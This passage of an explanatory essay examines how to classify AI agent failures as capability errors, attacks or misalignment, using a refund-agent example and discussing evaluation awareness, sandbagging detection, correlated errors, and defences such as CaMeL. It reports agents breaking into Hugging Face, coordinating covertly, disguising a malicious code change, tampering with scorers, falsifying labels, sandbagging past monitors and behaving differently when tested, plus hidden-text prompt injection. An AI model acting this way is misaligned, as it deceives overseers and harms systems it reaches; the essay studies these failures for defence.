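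The chosen fault combines several classes. An attacker who could cause it on purpose would be attacking the hardware to make a second attack, the injected text, more likely to work. The model's existing tendency to follow injected text would still be part of the explanation, since the injections succeeded 31% of the time without the fault.

### What one label leaves out

*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language model applications, attributes 76% of them to flaws in the model, 15% to abuse and 9% to technical flaws. The shares add up to 100%, so each case is assigned one cause. The break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to place in this scheme, because the model cheated, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, and both companies' software had technical flaws.

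"Model flaw" is also such a broad class that it could cover both an agent that misreads an order table and one that overpays to win good ratings. A company can therefore learn from the 76% figure that the model is often the problem, but not whether the model was incompetent or misaligned.

Ezell and colleagues' framework for AI agents avoids the first difficulty because it classifies contributing factors, and several can apply to the same incident. The factors fall into three groups: the system and its training, the context in which the agent works, and the agent's handling of the task. For the July incident, training that rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour belongs in the first group, the impossible tasks and the message board in the second, and the mistake about the scorer in the third.

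A list like this is more accurate than a single label, but it makes incidents harder to count and can make every factor look equally important. To find out which mattered most, investigators need comparisons, such as the one that showed a 100-fold difference between test and production conditions.

An early label can also affect what people look for. When the message traffic knocked out OpenAI's software service on 4 July, the company opened a security incident. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. But the leaders of the response didn't realise how important the messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day. If someone had also treated the episode as a question about the agents' behaviour, they might have asked why the agents were writing to each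 other. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

### Would two people choose the same labels?

Labels are of little use for comparing incidents if different people apply them differently. The share of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

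κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Suppose two people assigned *RealHarm*'s three causes at random, but with the same frequencies as in *RealHarm* (76%, 15% and 9%). They would agree in 0.76² + 0.15² + 0.09² = 61% of cases, mostly because both chose "model flaw". If two real raters agreed in 80% of cases, κ would be only (0.80 − 0.61) ÷ 0.39, or about 0.49.

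Careful definitions can produce much better agreement than that. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted failures of cooperating agents into 14 types. Their human raters reached a kappa of 0.88 after refining the definitions together, and a language model's labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77.

But most of these types describe things that a reader can see in a transcript, such as an agent ignoring what another agent told it. One group is called "inter-agent misalignment", which here means that the agents failed to work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some trouble like this, such as overwriting each other's work, but the main problem was how well they cooperated. So a high kappa for this taxonomy doesn't mean that raters would agree about misalignment in the sense of wrong aims.

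When a database uses a language model to label incidents, checks on the labels, such as those of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, can show whether the model classifies a report as a person would. They can't supply information missing from the report. The OECD entry, whose summary is marked "AI generated", dates from the day of OpenAI's first disclosure, five weeks before OpenAI and METR published their evidence about the agents' motives.

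Even with full transcripts, the result can depend on the criteria a rater uses. In its final search, METR found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own records. Its earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave a figure of around 50%.

In another case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. METR considered this plainly deceptive. The first AI analyst didn't make that clear. A second AI analyst thought even the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. All three had the same record of the agent's actions, but they differed on whether approval from other agents was any excuse.

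## Does the class change how to test?

Suppose the supplier of the shop's agent runs it on 3,000 practice returns and finds no wrong refunds. This result puts a fairly firm limit on how often the agent misreads orders. It gives almost no evidence about how the agent handles injected instructions, and it could mislead the shop if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

### No failures in 3,000 runs

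Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that if a complication has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, surgeons take the upper 95% limit on its probability to be about 3/n. This follows because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without the complication is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

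For 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1%, so the agent could still get about 1,000 in every million refunds wrong. The supplier would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the practice returns resemble real ones. If only 2% of orders contain more than one item, a representative sample of 3,000 includes about 60 such orders. Sixty clean runs put the limit for those orders at 5%. This agent is likely to misread them, so the supplier should test many more of them and then weight the results by how common each kind of order is.

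When these assumptions hold, the limit is reliable, because an agent that can't read an order table won't read it any better in a test. The same arithmetic applies to confabulation once the supplier decides whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

### When somebody is looking for the failure

An attacker designs emails to make the shop's AI fail. If each injected email has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Testing on the practice returns wouldn't reveal this risk, because ordinary customers don't hide instructions in white text.

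The 1% could mean either that every attack works one time in 100 or that one attack in 100 works every time. If a particular wording always works, whoever finds it needs only one email and can share the wording with others.

A test for attacks therefore needs an opponent that searches for weaknesses with about as much skill, information and patience as real attackers have. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-6 Astra. In one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, the attacking program could read Astra's answers and adjust its approach. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. In another test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks.

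Allowing for repeated attempts can make a good score look much worse. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, but at that rate an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

A search that finds nothing shows only that one attacker failed with one budget, and a better attacker may succeed later. The result doesn't set a limit like 3/n.

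### When the model can recognise a test

With misalignment, the assumption most likely to be wrong is that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Suppose the agent that favours customers overpays only when it thinks a return is real. If it recognises 95% of the practice returns as tests, only the other 150 can reveal the problem, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the clean record sets no upper limit. The supplier usually won't know how many the agent recognised.

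Models can recognise tests fairly well when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

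The scores depend partly on who wrote the transcripts. In a separate comparison, all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the models' judgements; ideally, it would explain none.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to be worse at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on an older set of transcripts. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. On prompts designed to separate a test's purpose from its formatting, the best score was only 0.622. Some of the apparent awareness is probably just familiarity with how test questions are laid out.

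A model may recognize a test when asked but not think of it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat models' answers to direct questions as an upper bound on test awareness, and what models write in their reasoning as a lower bound. They cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed this awareness in writing rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

Models also seem to notice tests without mentioning it. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's search for signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity and 0.8% only in the text. Monitors that read only the text would miss most of these cases.

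These measurements have already changed how evaluators report results. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenario and two similar ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real emergency.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, similarly concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm false labels would do. By the surgeons' rule, those 20,000 runs would put the upper limit on the falsification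 rate at 0.015%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

### What happens when awareness goes up or down

A high rate of test awareness is a problem only if it affects what the model does. Researchers can test this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering reduced one model's rate of test awareness from 17.7% to 0.81%, or raised it to 57.9%.

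*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to check its own results. Raising Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B's awareness of being tested cut its self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing awareness left the rate almost unchanged, perhaps because there was little to suppress, as only 0.8% of the unsteered answers contained words that suggested awareness. Awareness therefore probably did little to lower the original figure for this model, but a more aware model with the same disposition could look considerably safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%, but 42.6% of its answers showed awareness. Without steering it, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was less inclined to preserve itself or was behaving well because it was being tested.

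It takes less work to tell the model what kind of situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If these models behaved well only for graders, telling them that the situation was real should have increased compliance.

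Some of them may not have believed it, or may have thought it could also be true of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker in situations that looked like evaluations. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, since developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

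Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. When AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises with a simulated internet connection, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI stated more explicitly that internet access was off limits, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI noted that if it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. But the Claude models had wrongly decided that real systems were simulated, so a developer can't dismiss such results just because the model thought its targets weren't real.

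### Making tests more like real use

Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using audits in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment. At each step, the auditor drafted four possible actions and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the tested model. Another copy then chose the most realistic version.

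To measure the result, the researchers showed the tested model an audit beside a real conversation and asked it which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the improved audit | Concerning behaviour in improved audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
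| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Three of the models might have behaved better in the ordinary audits because they recognised them as tests, but the change in scores can't be attributed to awareness alone, because the improved audits also contained different temptations. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the auditor made them bluntly, but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the ordinary audits largely because it took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and couldn't reach a human. The improved audits didn't create that situation.

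Starting from real work avoids some of this. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write that turn while another model simulated the tools. A judge shown the simulated and original endings side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

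This is better evidence than a staged scenario, but it only covers programmers at OpenAI. The company considers it more useful for judging internal risk than for predicting outcomes for the public, because the two groups use the model differently.

A model that behaves differently in use was not necessarily deceiving its testers. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fragile model, which has adapted too closely to the quirks of tests, from one that uses signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two look the same within testing. The shop's agent might do worse with real customers because their emails are messier than the practice ones, which would be a capability failure.

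### Failing on purpose

A model can also deliberately do worse in a test than it would in use, which is called sandbagging. Developers add safeguards when a model shows dangerous skills, such as advanced hacking, so a low score might lead them to release it with too few. Sandbagging looks like a capability failure, but it would be misalignment if the model did it for an aim of its own.

Test answers can sometimes reveal deliberate failure. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing should score at about chance level, so someone who scores well below it probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect faked impairments. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing should give about 25 correct answers, and the probability of getting 10 or fewer is below one in 1,000.

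A model can avoid this trap by answering at random. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured options in particular positions rather than avoiding the right answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods in a contest at AISI. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. The researchers could use the password to verify that the missing skill was still there. A second team, which didn't know the password, had to find the sandbaggers.

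After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones, partly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's real answers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right.

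The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. One example can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so a large jump in score suggests that the model already had the skill. But honest models sometimes improved too, perhaps because the example showed them what kind of answer the test required. Evaluators should therefore train a comparable model known to be honest on the same example and see how much it improves.

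Training on a different task didn't reliably work, so the example has to come from the test where the evaluator suspects sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. For now, their method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be.

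Transcripts alone are much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 describes a check of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous skills, which found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is mildly reassuring, but the contest at AISI suggests that reading transcripts can miss a model that is good at acting weak. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could apparently do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI has not shown that the model does this without instructions.

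### How the car industry divides the work

Standards for road vehicles already divide safety work in roughly this way. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), its revision between 2016 and 2018 revealed the need for another approach, because a car can be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. For example, a camera system may work exactly as designed and still mistake a pedestrian for something else. That need led to ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

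| Standard | Required analysis | Similar failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Which hazards could follow from failures in the electronics or software, how serious they are, and how well built-in checks detect the faults | Someone renames a database column, and the payment code pays out the order total |
| ISO 21448 | Which hazards could follow from poor performance, poor awareness of the surroundings, a confusing interface or foreseeable misuse | The agent misreads an order with several items |
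| ISO/SAE 21434 | Which threats exist and how much risk each one poses | A customer hides white text in an email |

ISO 21448 is the closest to the statistical problem of the 3,000 returns. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers search for unknown unsafe situations, then change the design to make the ones they find safe. They continue until the remaining risk is acceptable.

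Some failures fall under more than one standard. If a vandal alters a road sign so that a car misreads it, the act is deliberate, which suggests ISO/SAE 21434. But nobody has broken into the car, and the weakness is in how it recognises signs, which ISO 21448 covers. Prompt injection is similar, because an attacker exploits a model's poor judgement about whose instructions to follow. If the security and performance teams each assume that the other is testing for such failures, neither team will test for them. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) argues that computing platforms for self-driving cars have to address all three standards at once.

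None of the three, at least as these papers describe them, includes a way to analyse a system with wrong aims. An engineer could try to treat wrong aims as another kind of inadequate performance under ISO 21448, but its method depends on finding dangerous situations and testing the car in them. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the dangerous situation is one where nobody is testing it, and engineers can't recreate that with a test the model recognises. Li and colleagues propose that evaluators measure how easily models recognise each safety test and publish that figure with the results. The figure would help readers judge how far to trust good test results, though it wouldn't reveal a model's aims.

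## Does the class change which fix works?

Once tests have shown that the shop's agent overpays, somebody has to decide what to change. Avizienis and colleagues list four ways to make a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system. Fault tolerance stops existing faults from causing failures. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what harm they are likely to do.

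| Means | The agent misreads orders | Emails contain hidden text | The agent favours customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The supplier trains it on orders with several items | The shop keeps customers' text away from the model that plans the payment | The supplier chooses a better score than customer ratings |
| Tolerance | A second model reads the order too | The payment software rejects refunds above the item's price | A clerk approves large refunds |
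| Removal | The supplier retrains it on the orders it got wrong | The supplier trains it to ignore such text | The supplier retrains it to refund only what the shop owes |
| Forecasting | A sample of ordinary returns gives an error rate | Hired attackers find out what they can achieve | Tests give a rate only if the agent doesn't recognise them |

Forecasting works best against ordinary mistakes. Avizienis and colleagues noted that security against intentional faults had no widely accepted basis in probability theory. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, even for ordinary mistakes, statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

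### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Fault tolerance often relies on redundancy. Suppose three checkers judge whether a refund is right, and the majority decides. Each checker is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single checker.

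Redundancy has to suit the fault. According to Avizienis and colleagues, identical copies are enough for hardware faults because parts break at different times, and rolling back and retrying can get past an elusive software fault. A solid software fault affects every copy, so engineers need separately designed versions.

Separate designs may not be enough either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

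Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Some of the students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases.

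The journal version appeared in 1986. Advocates of the voting method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Voting in groups of three still helped, cutting average failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, so voting removed mistakes that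 only one program in a group made, but it couldn't remove those that two shared. The most common shared mistake was computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

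Language models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

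Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in about one in eleven cases.

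Voting is therefore a reasonable fix for scattered errors, as Hägele and colleagues found when they averaged answers from o4-mini. It does little against a disposition that all the voters share. For example, three copies of the agent that favours customers would probably all approve the $400.

### Giving a confabulating model facts, or a way to decline

If the agent invents a delivery date because it has none, the obvious fix is to connect it to the courier's tracking system. Engineers call this retrieval, which means that software looks up relevant material and adds it to the text the model reads. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), which draws on about 60 earlier results, lists retrieval as a strong remedy for hallucination. It also finds that each fix mostly removes one kind of error and leaves the others. For example, letting a model run calculations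 in a program removes most arithmetic errors but won't supply a missing date.

They think developers can cover most failures in a narrow job, such as customer support, because the same few kinds recur. No finite set of fixes would cover every possible use. Even in the shop, retrieval won't help when the courier has no date for the lamp.

The agent then needs to be willing to say so. OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucination compared two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while its share of right answers was only two points lower, at 22%. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of rewarding abstention. It suggests that a model can avoid many false answers while losing few correct ones, although a ranking by correct answers alone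 would still put o4-mini first.

A second model can also check the first one's claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the researchers used one method to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, the formula predicts that both would accept 4.2% of false claims if they are from the same family and 3.3% if they are from different families. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 1%. Halving both error rates at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce the 4.2%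 to 2.0%, so a more accurate checker probably helps more than one from another company.

In the worst comparison of the models' written verdicts, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues could catch some of these errors without knowing the right answers by also asking about the opposite claims. A model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger must be wrong about one of them. But this check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

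### Keeping the email away from the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) limits the actions that untrusted text can cause, instead of training a model to resist injected instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that CaMeL uses two models. One sees the user's request but not the email, and writes a short program. The other reads the email but can't use any tools. Software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks a security policy.

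In the shop, the first model might write a program that finds the name of the broken item in the email, looks up its price and refunds that amount. White text might make the second model return the name of a more expensive item, but it couldn't add another payment, because the program's steps are already fixed. A policy could also require the refund amount to come from the order record. CaMeL is a form of fault tolerance because it contains the error but leaves the second model vulnerable to injection.

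Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on an extension of AgentDojo in which agents delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. CaMeL can fail when one agent copies untrusted text into its request to another, because the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. A version that keeps instructions and untrusted data separate when agents delegate reduced the rate to 0.0%.

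The main drawback is that some tasks go unfinished. As *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, most defences can't support tasks that depend on context the agent discovers while working. If a customer emails to ask for the new lamp to go to an office, a plan the model wrote before anyone opened the email may have no step for that.

Estimates of this loss in task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL, when run with the small model GPT-4o-mini, stopped every attack and completed only 30% of tasks, even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones, perhaps because a better planner can foresee more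 of what an email might contain.

A shop could accept some risk to get more work done. In tests of 15 models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. Task completion was about 6 to 12 percentage points higher with three less strict defences, but they let through between 214 and 676 attacks. CaMeL can also be expensive to run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), it increased the models' output on 17 computer-use tasks from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

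CaMeL's security isn't guaranteed in every setting either. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it had a defence success rate of only 54.8% and completed 77.0% of tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from a CaMeL-style control, but it adapted the design to a different kind of agent and doesn't extend the conclusion to CaMeL in general. Policies may explain part of the variation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, some injections got through.

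None of this would help with an agent that favours customers. If the model that writes the plan favours them, it can write a generous refund into the program, and the software will run it.

### Training against covert actions

Removing a leaning usually means changing the model. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, describes teaching the models written principles against deception and training them to reason about these before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

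Both rates fell about 30-fold, far more than voting among copies could be expected to achieve. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and the headline rates don't show how much.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor planted in a model. The backdoor made the model misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger, so anyone who tested the model without the trigger could have concluded that the training had worked.

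Preventing the disposition may be easier, if developers can find what causes it. For example, Anthropic could stop using the exercises that rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details. Monitoring is a form of tolerance, because it can stop a harmful action without changing the model's disposition to attempt it. Monitoring can also fail, as when Mythos 5's reasoning led Anthropic's monitor to classify real targets as simulated.

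### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the shop blames the white text for the $400 refund and installs CaMeL, but the agent overpaid because it favours customers. Hidden instructions will mostly stop working, but the agent will keep overpaying. If the white text was the cause and the shop blames the agent's bias instead, the supplier may spend weeks retraining the agent while the next customer who uses white text still gets $400.

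Labelling the leaning as a capability failure could make the problem worse. The supplier might respond with a more capable model trained on the same customer ratings. That model would read the order table correctly and might find more convincing excuses for a large refund.

Anthropic's first verdict on the Claude incidents carried a similar risk. If the company had only sealed the exercises, a model inclined to carry on when it might be doing harm would have kept that inclination in its other work. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where agents soon set up a new message board after the company rebuilt the service behind the old one. Monitors might have raised the alarm sooner, but they wouldn't have changed what the agents were inclined to do.

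Retraining alone would also have been a poor fix, because it would have left a route to the internet open to the next model with a different bad tendency, or to a human intruder.

### Do enough layers make the label unimportant?

There is a good case for worrying less about the label, because some fixes work even if the shop doesn't know why the agent failed. If the payment software rejects any refund above the price of the broken item, it stops the $400 payment whether the agent misread the order, obeyed the white text or wanted to please the customer.

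Safety engineers call the use of several such protections defence in depth. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail in only one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail in 10% of cases, and the single safeguard is better.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure makes joint failures much more common. If two layers each fail in 1% of cases, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, both will fail together in about one case in 900, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

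Dung and Mai compared seven methods for aligning models against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see how much the methods' weaknesses overlap. Three of the cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way, for example by behaving well only in situations like those in training. The comparison rests on theoretical judgements that Dung and Mai call exploratory, so it doesn't give a probability that the methods will fail together. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work differently from the seven methods.

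The price limit and retraining also work differently, so together they probably protect the shop better than two rounds of similar training would. A second language model may add less, because it could misread the same table, follow the same white text or share the first model's leaning. An attacker will look for an email that gets past every layer, so the shop can't estimate the combined risk by multiplying failure rates it measured on ordinary returns. If developers tested every layer in situations that the model recognised as tests, all the layers could look sound and then fail together in use.

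Even an independent layer covers only what its designers thought of. An agent that wants to please customers could falsely report that a second item was broken and refund both within the price limit, while an agent that merely reads the wrong line has no such reason to look for a way around the limit.

Layers can also hide how badly the system is doing. Avizienis and colleagues warn that a mechanism that silently compensates for errors may hide a gradual loss of redundancy. If the software reduces $400 to $40 every day and nobody reads its log, the shop may not notice that this check is its only protection.

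For faults that arose in development, they say engineers may first isolate the fault with a workaround and remove it later. The shop can add the price limit this afternoon without knowing why the agent overpaid, but it needs a diagnosis before it pays for a clearer order table, a restricted email reader or a retrained model.

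## Does the class change who must report, pay or answer?

OpenAI did not have to tell California that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local. Most reporting duties depend on how much harm an incident caused, but a few depend on what the model was doing. Under those few, how an incident is classified can determine whether the state is told about it.

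### Which incidents must developers report?

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and neither depends on a model's aims. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers any malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
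- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions under the draft guidance. A provider normally has 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. The shop's returns agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to its refunds anyway.

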